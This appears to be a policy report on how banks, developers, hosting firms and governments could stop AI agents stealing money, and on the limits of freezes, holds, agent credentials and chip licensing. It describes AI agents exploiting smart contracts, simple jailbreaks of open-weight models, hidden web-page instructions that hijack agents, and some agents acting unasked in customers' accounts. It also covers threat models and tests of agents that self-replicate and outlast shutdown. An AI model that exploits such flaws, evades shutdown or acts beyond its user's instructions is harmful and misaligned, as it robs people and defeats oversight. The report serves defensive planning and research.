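The largest known crypto theft shows how little victims may recover. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, Ethereum's currency, and related tokens from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The thieves had tampered with software Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so staff authorised the theft believing it was a routine transaction.

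Two months later, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 3.84% of the money, about $54 million, was frozen. Investigators had lost track of another 28%. The remaining 69% was still traceable, so anyone could see on a public record which addresses it had reached, but this did not give anyone the power to move it back.

Freezing works best on tokens that have an issuer. Tether, which issues USDT, a token meant to stay worth one dollar, can add an address to a blocklist in the token's program, which then blocks any transfer from that address. The Brazilian court's freeze after the C&M theft involved USDT. But a freeze requires several approvals, and the first may be publicly visible before the last takes effect. AMLBot, a company that traces crypto, reported in 2025 that targets had moved about $78 million out of addresses during such gaps. An AI agent could watch for the first approval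 around the clock.

Ether and bitcoin have no issuer or blocklist. The Bybit thieves quickly exchanged most of their other tokens for ether, which the issuers of those tokens could not freeze. They failed to exchange about $43 million of one token because withdrawing it took eight hours, which gave its operators time to block the withdrawal and recover the tokens.

Exchanges run by companies can freeze stolen coins when a thief tries to sell them, but thieves can avoid these exchanges by using services that run on shared software. Much of the money stolen from Bybit passed through THORChain, a network of independent operators that swaps coins between blockchains. Some operators voted to halt ether trades, but others soon reversed the decision.

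### Programs with nobody to call

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves money, such as those that run decentralised exchanges. Some developers can pause their contracts, and some contracts release large sums only after a delay. These features have to be in place before an attack, and users may object to a pause because whoever controls it can also lock honest customers out of their money.

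The power to pause a contract may also expire. In November 2025, a thief exploited a flaw in Balancer, a decentralised exchange, to take more than $120 million. Balancer's developers could pause some newer pools of money but not many of the older ones, because those contracts allowed pausing only for a limited period, which had ended. The operators of Berachain, a smaller blockchain affected by the same flaw, stopped their whole network. This is much harder on a blockchain with thousands of independent operators.

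AI agents can already find and exploit flaws in smart contracts. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten models for Anthropic on copies of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited. Together, the models produced working attacks on 207 of them, worth $550 million in simulated money. Some models may have learned about the older thefts in training. On contracts exploited after the models' training data ended, the three strongest models took up to $4.6 million in simulated money. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value, so the total reflects how much money those contracts held more than how often the agents succeeded.

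Xiao and colleagues also gave two models 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two previously unknown flaws, worth a total of $3,694. Running one of the models on all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of only $218, but the researchers expected costs to fall sharply as models improved. They also found that the value of the attacks models could carry out had doubled about every 1.3 months over the previous year.

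Later models have done better. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm published EVMbench, a different test of the same kind of skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72% on the test's attack tasks, compared with 32% for GPT-5, which was about six months older. Developers have released considerably stronger models since.

Xiao and colleagues carried out their attacks only in simulations, but the two new flaws show how hard it can be to protect the money. The developers of one contract did not answer the researchers' warning, but an anonymous volunteer moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other contract. Four days after the AI found the flaw in that contract, an unrelated attacker used it to take about $1,000, which shows that shutting down the agent that finds a flaw does not stop others from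 finding it.

### Ten minutes of theft, with and without a hold

The agent in the earlier hypothetical theft drains $5 million a minute from a group of banks. Suppose this time it targets a single bank, which cuts it off after ten minutes, when the agent has sent $50 million.

If the payments are instant, all $50 million has settled. The bank sends recalls, but the thief's accomplices have already started moving the money. If the bank recovers 30%, as BMP did in its first few days, it loses $35 million.

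If the bank holds every payment for an hour, the first one is not due to leave for another 50 minutes. Staff cancel the whole queue and the bank loses nothing. For a steady theft that outlasts the hold, the amount that gets out is:

amount sent = rate of loss × (time until cut-off − length of hold)

If the bank needed 65 minutes to cut off the agent, it would lose $25 million with a one-hour hold and $325 million without one, before any recoveries. The hold reduces losses as much as cutting off the agent an hour sooner would, and few improvements to a kill switch could save that much time.

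A hold only works if staff watch the queue around the clock and can pick out the fraudulent payments, and if the agent cannot release them itself. The bank also has to detect the theft from its own records. BMP learned of its losses from a bank that had received some of the money. A one-hour hold would have delayed both the money and that bank's phone call by an hour, so if BMP had then responded at the same speed, just as much money would have got out.

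### What delay costs everyone else

Holding every payment would inconvenience many honest customers. Suppose a bank sends a million instant payments a day and 100 of them are fraudulent. A one-hour hold would delay 999,900 honest payments to give staff a chance to catch those 100. A shopper could not pay at the till, and a tenant might have to wait for the keys to a flat. Small firms that pay suppliers out of the day's takings would need to keep more cash in reserve. Long delays might also make customers doubt the bank.

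The law may also rule out a general hold. EU banks have to complete an instant transfer within ten seconds or reject it. British banks can delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours, but only if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They must normally tell the customer and cover any charges or interest that the delay causes.

It makes more sense to hold only the payments most likely to be part of a large theft, such as those over $10,000 to new recipients. Most customers would rarely notice. A thief's agent could split the $50 million into about 5,050 payments of $9,900, sending only eight or nine a second for ten minutes, so the bank would also need a limit on the total. If it held all payments to new recipients once their total passed $2 million in an hour, the agent would reach that limit in 24 seconds, and the rest of the money would wait for a person to check it.

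In September 2025, Brazil's central bank capped individual transfers at R$15,000, about $2,775, at institutions that it had not yet authorised, as Bloomberg's *Fintechs Face New Rules in Brazil as Cyberattacks Show Gaps* (2025) reports. The payments stolen from BMP averaged R$3.3 million. Under such a cap, the thieves would have needed about 36,000 payments instead of 166 to steal the same amount. A program could send that many, but the volume would be easy to notice. The cap also prevents honest customers of these institutions from making large purchases, such as a car, with a single transfer.

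Another approach is to arrange in advance for someone to cover the loss. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a proposal by researchers at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two startups. A third party would hold the fee of the company offering an AI agent until the agent had done the job. Before the agent could touch a customer's money, the company would have to put up collateral, and an insurer could promise to repay the customer if the agent failed.

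The researchers acknowledge that nobody can yet price this risk accurately. T54 Labs, one of the startups, is developing the system, which could help a customer whose own agent makes a bad trade. But a bank robbed by a stranger's agent would have no such agreement to claim under, and would still have to find the money before the thief moved it again.

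## What if many people and firms run the agents?

The thieves who robbed BMP got in through one company, so Brazil's central bank could close that route by disconnecting the company. Agents run by thousands of people may not all depend on one company. They may use several developers' models, run on several clouds and serve customers in dozens of countries. Even if all those models still run on their developers' own machines, no single company can stop every agent.

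The people running the agents don't have to be working together. One criminal group might open hundreds of accounts with different developers, but a successful method can also spread among criminals who have never met. Ordinary customers' agents could also cause trouble, for example if thousands of them read the same web page and followed instructions an attacker had hidden in it.

### What a developer can do, and what it cannot see

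A developer can ban the accounts behind an attack or withdraw the model they use. Banning them requires identifying them, which a careful criminal can make hard by dividing the work among several accounts. One account asks for help with a bank's login page, another for a program that fills in forms, and a third for a way to sort transaction records. An honest programmer might ask for any of these. The criminal then combines the answers on a separate machine that the developer can't see.

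If the accounts are with different developers, each developer has only some of the requests. Other companies hold the rest of the evidence.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Requests to its own model and the account that sent them | Requests to other developers' models; losses at the bank |
| Hosting company | Which machines are running, who rents them and where they connect | The content of encrypted traffic; agents on other clouds |
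| Data intermediary, such as Plaid | Which agents read which accounts through its service | Agents that log in with a customer's password |
| Bank | Logins and payments at that bank | What the customer asked the agent to do; losses at other banks |

Banks have incomplete information even about honest agents. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

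Suppose the agents in the $5-million-a-minute theft use four developers' models in equal numbers. If all four developers cut off the agents' access after 20 minutes, the banks lose $100 million. If the developers act at 20, 40, 60 and 80 minutes instead, the banks lose $250 million. If the agents can switch models, which often requires only a small change to the harness, the theft continues at full speed until the fourth developer acts, and the banks lose $400 million.

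Withdrawing a model also takes it away from defenders, who may need it to read logs or repair software. Hugging Face reported that even safeguards and restrictions on proprietary models had hindered its response in July, as Covino and colleagues note.

### Customers' agents and the banks' blocks

Within weeks of Muse's launch in September 2026, large U.S. banks were refusing access to such agents. On October 13, Dimon told investors that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", as Hong reports. Citigroup, Bank of America and the brokerage Charles Schwab took a similar position the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week. Royal Bank of Canada soon blocked outside agents too, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*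 (2026).

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on October 22 that major U.S. banks had detected unauthorised agents, the ones mentioned earlier, inside customers' accounts. Customers had let most of them in with their own passwords, though most banks' rules forbid such logins even when the customer agrees. Some agents seemed to act unasked, and some had also contacted call centres.

These claims need some caution because Mills relied on unnamed sources and gave no number of agents or sum of money. Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Beliūnas notes in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (2026) that the blocks began before Mills's article appeared. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not observed rogue agents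 on its platforms, which fits the banks' general statement to Mills that they had seen no rogue agents or hacks affecting customers' funds. The banks clearly had trouble controlling access, but nobody has shown that it led to a theft.

### Why a bank cannot easily revoke a shared login

A bank can end an agent's session in seconds, but the agent still has the password and can log in again. If the bank cancels the password, the customer has to prove their identity and choose a new password, which they may give to the same agent. Sending a code to the customer's phone may not help, since a customer who wants the agent to get in will pass the code on. The bank could block the internet address the agent connects from, but an agent on the customer's laptop uses the customer's own address, so the block would affect the customer too. Blocking the agent from the website also wouldn't stop it from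 phoning the call centre.

The customer has no finer control. If three agents have the password and one misbehaves, changing it shuts out all three.

A bank that blocks every agent at least doesn't have to decide which ones are harmful. Suppose a bank recognises a million automated logins in a day, and thieves' agents make 1,000 of them. A test that catches 99% of the thieves' logins and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 990 thieves' logins and 9,990 honest ones, so about ten of every eleven blocked logins would be harmless.

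### Giving an agent its own access

A bank would have more choices if each agent had its own credentials, with narrower powers than the customer's. The identification standard that Meta announced on October 6, 2026 with Sierra, a company that makes AI customer-service agents, would allow this. The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", would work at a bank roughly as follows:

1. The bank publishes a small file on its website that tells agents how to connect and sign in.
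2. The agent's software reads the file and proves which company's agent it is with a digital signature.
3. The customer signs in on the bank's own page, so the agent never handles the password. The customer then chooses whether the agent may view the account, make changes, or both.
4. The bank gives the agent's software its own credentials, which last until the customer or the bank revokes them.

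If the agent misbehaves, the bank can cancel its access without affecting the customer's password or other agents. It can also refuse all agents from one company. Eric Charles of Datalayer, which makes programming kits for the protocol, describes another safeguard in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (2026). Before a consequential action, the company sends a precise proposal and the customer approves that exact version, so an agent could not get approval for a $40 payment and then raise it to $4,000.

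The standard is too new, and its permissions too coarse, to protect a bank by itself. The October draft let customers choose only between read-only and write access and left finer limits for later, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) by poppy.md, an independent tracker. Unless the bank added its own limits, an agent allowed to pay a gas bill might be able to empty the account. Version 1.0 followed in November, but *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, lists signed approvals and payments tied to an approval as future work. On November 17, three online shops and the financial company Mercury were still publishing files for version 0.4, which agents built only for version 1.0 cannot use. Companies can also let agents sign in with the customer's password, which brings back part of the original problem.

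### Sacks's case and the banks' objections

Sacks argues that banks should support agents that follow their users' directions and let those users "grant, limit, and revoke access", with read-only access as an "interim step". If banks refuse all agents, customers who want one may keep sharing passwords, and the agents will have a reason to pass as human. Poppy's designers similarly say that companies are working to detect agents while agents try to avoid detection. A bank would then know less about who is using its systems, which would make an attack harder to contain.

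Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) gives figures from the economist at the investment firm Apollo who suggested that agents could cause a bank run. Agents could find accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average U.S. checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, almost half of their combined earnings.

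The banks' stated objections still deserve an answer. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account, and wants to settle who pays if an AI agent authorises the wrong payment. It is also working with agent providers so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, Albu reports, although they may share the banks' worry about losing deposits.

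Both sides accept read-only access for now. Sacks wants access to be limited and revocable, which a bank cannot provide through a shared password. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how soon agents should be able to move money and on what terms.

Banks are warning that customers may have to bear the losses an agent causes. Bank of America has told customers by email that, subject to consumer protections, they could be responsible for what an agent does with a login they shared (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). Beliūnas reports that from November 24, Wells Fargo treats an agent's actions as the customer's own.

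If a customer gives someone their login, U.S. rules on electronic payments generally treat that person's transfers as authorised until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. It is less clear how these rules apply to an AI agent. If they do apply, a customer could revoke the agent's authority with a phone call, but the bank would still need a way to recognise and block the agent. Leaving customers with the loss until they notify the bank gives them a reason to report trouble quickly, but it also weakens the bank's reason to pay for better detection.

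### Identifiers, permissions and shared alerts

Poppy competes with several other standards that cover different parts of the problem. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) explains that Visa's TAP proves an agent's identity, whereas Poppy covers what the customer has allowed the agent to do. A bank needs to know both, because a genuine agent may lack permission and a thief's agent may present a permission stolen from a genuine one.

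Authenticated delegation uses a signed record that identifies the customer, the agent and the company responsible for the agent, and sets out the permitted actions and an expiry date. The bank checks the signatures against a list of companies it trusts, then checks whether the record permits the requested payment. If something goes wrong and the record is genuine, the bank's staff know at once which company to call.

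If a customer has given an agent access to accounts at two banks and one bank revokes it, the revocation does not automatically spread to the other bank, which needs a separate warning. Privacy protections can also make it harder for banks to connect their records of a customer. Datalayer's kits give each company a different identifier for the same customer to prevent companies from tracking people, so two banks cannot tell from the identifiers alone that they share a customer.

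The company that makes the agent can connect those accounts, so it is well placed to cancel the agent's access everywhere. It is also an attractive target, because a thief who took over its systems might be able to act for all of its customers at once.

Covino and colleagues propose three measures to close some of these gaps: persistent, verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, a common standard for security alerts, and an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange" in which the main model developers and cloud companies would detect and disrupt hostile agents. A bank could send its evidence of a theft to the exchange, and every member could search its own records at once. An exchange like this might have connected Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's before July 20.

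The members would have to agree on how much evidence justifies a ban. If every developer acted automatically on every alert, a false alert could cut off an innocent company everywhere, and attackers might send false alerts to make that happen. Members would also need rules for sharing customers' data, and those rules may differ between countries.

A hostile agent can leave out its identifier, steal one or use one registered to a front company. If most honest agents had identifiers, a hostile agent without one would still be easier to find. Suppose 90% of the honest agents in the earlier example identified themselves, and the bank tested only agents without identifiers. It would wrongly block 999 honest agents instead of 9,990, and about half of the agents it blocked would belong to thieves. However, an agent that imitated a human customer well enough would never reach the test. Identifiers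 also do not stop an attacker from tricking an honest agent into causing harm.

### Agents with their own wallets

An agent that holds the secret key to a crypto wallet does not need a bank account. It may be able to use the money in the wallet to rent computers and pay for access to a model. If a hosting company closes the agent's account, the agent can try to open another elsewhere without its operator's bank card.

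How easily others can stop the payments depends on the wallet's design. If a company holds the key on the agent's behalf, it can refuse to sign. A wallet that is a smart contract can give the agent a key that has a daily spending cap and that the owner can cancel. Neither option exists if the agent's software has the only key and the wallet has no built-in limits. Responders then have to stop the agent, or wait for the money to reach an exchange or token issuer that can freeze it.

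If responders delete such an agent by wiping a machine that holds the only copy of its key, nobody can move the stolen money again, so the victims cannot get it back. Responders should first isolate the machine and try to copy the key. Some operators keep the key in sealed hardware that even they cannot read, so that users don't have to trust them. In that case, copying the key may be impossible.

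Decentralised computing services, where many independent owners rent out their machines, remove another place to cut the agent off. Each owner can stop the agent on their own machine, but there may be no company with authority over them all. This makes the developer of a hosted model especially important, because an agent that depends on the model cannot plan its next step after the developer closes the agent's account. Transfers the agent has already signed may still go through.

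Governments have limited power over programs that nobody controls. Sanctions can discourage honest companies from dealing with such a program, but they do not switch it off. In August 2022, the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. Its main website went offline and usage fell, but its smart contracts kept running on Ethereum. In November 2024, a U.S. appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no authority to sanction the contracts that nobody could change, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

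### Acting across borders

Police have faced a similar problem with botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that take orders from criminals' servers. One botnet, Emotet, began as a program for stealing bank logins. German police started investigating it in 2018, and in January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of its servers. They acted together because the criminals could have used any remaining servers to rebuild the botnet. The authorities also sent the infected computers an update that removed the program, but criminals had revived Emotet by November 2021.

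Stopping AI agents could require just as many parties to act, with much less time to prepare. A bank in Singapore might need a developer in California to ban an account, a hosting company in the Netherlands to isolate a machine and an exchange in Dubai to freeze some coins. Companies can often suspend a customer under their own terms of service, but they may need a legal request before they reveal the customer's identity. The bank should therefore first ask them to stop the activity and preserve the evidence, and ask for the customer's name afterwards.

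Even within a country, banks have different policies on agents, so an attacker shut out of a large bank can try a less restrictive one. Yang, in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts*, reports that some smaller U.S. banks admit agents while some of the largest restrict them. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, reports that in September Bank of America, Capital One and other large banks published joint principles for purchases by agents, but payment companies were already moving ahead with the technology.

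### Places where many agents can be stopped together

Agents run by different operators on different models still have to pass through the gateway of the bank they are attacking. Blocking most of the theft there can help more than waiting for each developer in turn to ban its agents completely. In the example with four developers, suppose the banks' gateways stopped 90% of the theft from minute 20 and the rest continued until minute 80. The banks would lose $130 million, compared with $250 million if they waited for the developers.

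That result requires every bank under attack to act at the same time, so if the agents were robbing 50 banks, 50 teams would have to recognise and block the theft. A payment system or a company that connects several banks could act for all of them, but a broad block also stops honest payments. The Brazilian central bank's disconnection of C&M stopped them at almost 300 institutions. A data intermediary such as Plaid could cut one agent's connection to many banks with less disruption, but only if the agent used its service.

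When the agents share a fault, the company that supplies them is better placed to stop them. If an update to a popular personal agent made it move customers' savings by mistake, its maker could pause the agent everywhere while banks were still comparing complaints. Makers of legitimate agents want to be easy to reach in such a case. Criminals want to be hard to reach, and because they know that a developer can ban them, they have good reason to spread their agents across several developers.

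## What if the developer no longer controls the model?

Criminals can also avoid the developer by running the model themselves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, usually for free. The agent's harness then sends its requests to a computer that the criminals own or rent, so the developer never sees them. The developer has no account to close and may not know that the criminals have a copy.

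A developer that has published a model's weights can take them off its own website, but other people can keep sharing their copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the resulting risk of misuse irreversible. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, control access or withdraw the model.

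The developer's last chance to intervene therefore comes before the release. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai used the delay to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave only selected security partners access during that time. Z.ai could still have decided not to release the weights before the two weeks ended.

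### Why the safeguards come off

Some safeguards, such as software that screens requests and staff who ban customers, sit outside the model and work only on requests that reach the developer's machines. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse harmful requests. This training adjusts the model's weights, so people who have the weights can train the model further and undo it.

They may not need to go to that trouble. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task in AISI's tests, the testers just asked again. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, to help them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple techniques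 got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues did this work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

CAISI, the U.S. government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, but that the model seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models.

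Some researchers are trying to build models that nobody can retrain for harmful purposes. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, give this idea their lowest rating for technical readiness, meaning it has no working prototype.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can run it privately too. The developer can fix the weakness that let the thief in, but it can't switch off the stolen copy.

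A theft can be worse than a public release because the thief may get a model that the developer considers too dangerous to sell. The developer may also not know that the weights have been stolen. But a thief may keep the weights secret, and then far fewer people can misuse them.

The best time to stop such a theft is while the thief is still copying the weights. Copying one terabyte of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about two and a quarter hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, copying takes more than nine days, which gives staff much longer to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in 2025. Barnett and colleagues think weight security in general still needs significant work.

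### How far behind are open-weight models?

In the June 2026 speech, Breeden said open models may lag the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. The figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which took it from outside data and used it to describe models' general abilities. AISI has since published its own measurements of cyber skills, which matter more for an attack on a bank.

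AISI gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders, so neither model would necessarily get as far inside a well-guarded bank.

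Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports on a test of GLM-5.3 by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also estimates models' overall abilities.

| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyber skills, open models released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 6–7 months |
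| Epoch AI | Overall abilities, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

It is hard to tell from these figures whether the gap is closing. AISI found that it had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the gap in overall abilities grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Barry's result for the newer GLM-5.3 also falls at the upper end of AISI's range for GLM-5.2.

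How far open models seem to lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will do on unfamiliar work. On CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A bank that looked only at that score might conclude that there was no gap.

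### What the gap gives defenders

During these months, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws that most attackers can't yet find. Anthropic initially gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

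A bank is protected from a flaw only once somebody has written a fix and the bank has installed it. If the gap is six months, and it takes two months to find a flaw, two to write and test the fix, and three to install it at every bank, some banks will be a month late. Skipping the testing would be unsafe. Breeden points out that patching can itself cause disruption, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

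A published fix also helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. For each of six consecutive Firefox releases, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use such a page to steal passwords saved in the browser, including those of bank customers or employees.

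Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took GLM-5.3 at most 48 hours, with the fastest taking 12. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preliminary tests and on building a realistic environment, though an attacker could spread that cost over many attacks. GLM-5.3 failed against Google's Chrome browser after similar spending. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them.

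Even perfect patching would not have stopped some of the thefts described earlier, because the thieves who robbed BMP bought an employee's login and the attackers in India altered payment records. The gap also doesn't help a bank once an attack has begun. Staff still have to notice the attack and agree on a response, which takes just as long whether the model behind it is open or closed.

### Have criminals used open-weight models against banks?

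The most detailed report of AI agents attacking banks is *CARLIY0S*, published by the security company Straiker in October 2026 and based on material from the attackers' own systems. It describes how CyberCartel, a group that has targeted Latin American businesses since at least 2012, used a system of several AI models to attack more than 400 banks and other financial institutions. Four agents running on Claude assessed possible attacks and debated targets, and one of them made the final decision. A database of stolen credentials contained 4,493 records, including 903 account numbers.

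The group's models included Claude from Anthropic, Grok from xAI and Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot publishes weights for Kimi models, so a criminal could run one privately. But Straiker describes the group's models as commercial, which suggests that the group used the companies' own services. If so, all three companies could have closed its accounts. The case is good evidence that criminals combine models from several developers, but it does little to show that they have attacked banks with models nobody could withdraw.

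The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks* and Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* both rely on Straiker's findings, so neither article independently confirms those findings. Straiker sells protection against such attacks. The figure of 400 also needs care, because Straiker's headline gives it as the number of institutions attacked, while the Tom's Hardware headline reports that passwords and details were stolen from all of them.

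Clear cases of criminals using private copies of models may be hard to find even if they exist. When a criminal uses a hosted model, the developer has records of the requests and can publish what it finds, as Anthropic did after the 2025 espionage campaign. If the criminal runs a private copy, those records are on the criminal's own machine. Hugging Face could not tell in July whether its intruder was using a hosted model or an open-weight one, even though it had a log of the intruder's actions.

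Low prices may attract criminals to open-weight models as much as secrecy does. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

### Can an agent copy itself and keep running?

A criminal who runs a private copy still has to find computers for it and pay the bills. An agent that could do both itself might keep running after the police arrested its operator. If it could also make new copies faster than responders found them, shutting it down might become impossible.

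*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) describes how AI agents could operate outside their developer's control. Agents with access to their own weights would first get money, for example by tricking businesses into paying false invoices. They would spend it on computing power, run more copies of themselves and spread the copies over many hidden groups of machines. METR found no decisive barrier to this if the agents were capable enough, and thought the authorities would struggle to find all the groups.

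AISI's test *RepliBench* (2025) measures the skills an agent would need to self-replicate, including getting money and computing power, copying weights out of a protected system, and setting up a copy that keeps running. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. When only the hardest version of each task was counted, the number fell to nine. Models could rent cloud computers and steal weights from systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running reliably. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

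AISI later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. An agent that succeeds at 60% of separate tasks is much less likely to complete the whole process. If it had a 60% chance of passing each of four consecutive stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. With a 90% chance at each stage, that would rise to 66%. A real agent could retry a failed stage, but each failure might alert somebody.

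In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China tried a simpler version with open-weight models, asking agents to start a working copy of themselves on the computer they were already using. One model succeeded in nine of ten trials and another in five of ten. The agents did not have to hide, or break into or pay for another machine, so the experiment covers only the easiest part of what METR described.

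Models have improved a lot since these tests. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matches closed models released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would probably do much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RepliBench too, although AISI cautions against using its cyber results to judge other abilities.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had some of the relevant skills, such as breaking into servers. But they depended on models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs. That would not have stopped an agent running on its own copy of the weights on someone else's server.

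### What responders can still cut off

Many people who use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them instead of using their own machines. They send requests to the company, much as they would with a closed model. The company can close a criminal's account, but the criminal can then get the same model from a competitor. This is easier than switching to a different model, which may behave differently and need new instructions.

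A criminal who wants more privacy can rent a whole machine and install the model on it. The company that owns the machine can still turn it off, but it must first learn which machine it is. The bank may see only the address of the computer running the harness, while the model runs somewhere else. If responders halt only the harness, the criminal can connect a new one to the same model within minutes. Responders therefore need the hosting company's connection records to trace the model as well.

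Closing a payment account works more slowly. If a card company or crypto exchange freezes the money that pays for a rented machine, the machine keeps running until the prepaid time runs out or the hosting company cuts it off for nonpayment. A freeze could still help against an agent that has to keep paying for its own computers. It does nothing if the agent is using a stolen cloud account, because the bill goes to the victim.

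Machines the criminal owns are the hardest to reach. An internet provider can disconnect them and the police can seize them, but only after someone has located them. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, but smaller ones are catching up. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

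Shutting down only some of the machines may still give the bank more time to respond. Suppose a thief runs 100 copies of an agent, 98 on rented machines and two at home, and together they steal $5 million a minute. If the hosting companies shut down the rented machines, the remaining two steal $100,000 a minute. A bank that can afford to lose $500 million would then have more than 80 hours to stop them instead of 100 minutes. The bank would gain much less time if the two remaining agents could take over the other copies' payments, since sending a payment needs very little computing power.

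The target's gateway works just as well when the developer no longer controls the model. A bank's own agents are also no harder to stop if they run on an open-weight model, since the bank controls the machines. But when an outsider holds the weights, nobody can remove the model, so an attack that the target has contained can resume at another bank or on another day. Governments would have to decide on any measures that affect the whole internet, and these would harm many people besides the attacker.

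### Chips that need a licence

Some researchers have proposed controlling the chips that AI models run on. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, for chips that work only with valid authorisation. Such a system could operate as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a protected circuit that can check digital signatures.
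2. A licensing body issues a signed licence for that chip, which is valid for a limited time or a limited amount of computing.
3. The chip checks the licence regularly and stops, or slows down, when it expires.

The licensing body would cut off a dangerous agent by refusing to renew the licences of the chips the agent was using. This would work even if the agent had a copy of its own weights and the owner of the chips refused to cooperate.

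However, licensing would probably be too slow to stop a theft. Like the access tokens described earlier, a licence keeps working until it expires. If licences lasted 30 days, the licensing body would wait 15 days on average for one to expire. With one-hour licences, the average wait would be 30 minutes, but a fault at the licensing body could stop honest companies' AI systems worldwide within an hour, including those at banks. The body would also need to know which chips the agent was using. Licensing is therefore better suited to stopping an agent that survives for months than an attack that lasts a few hours.

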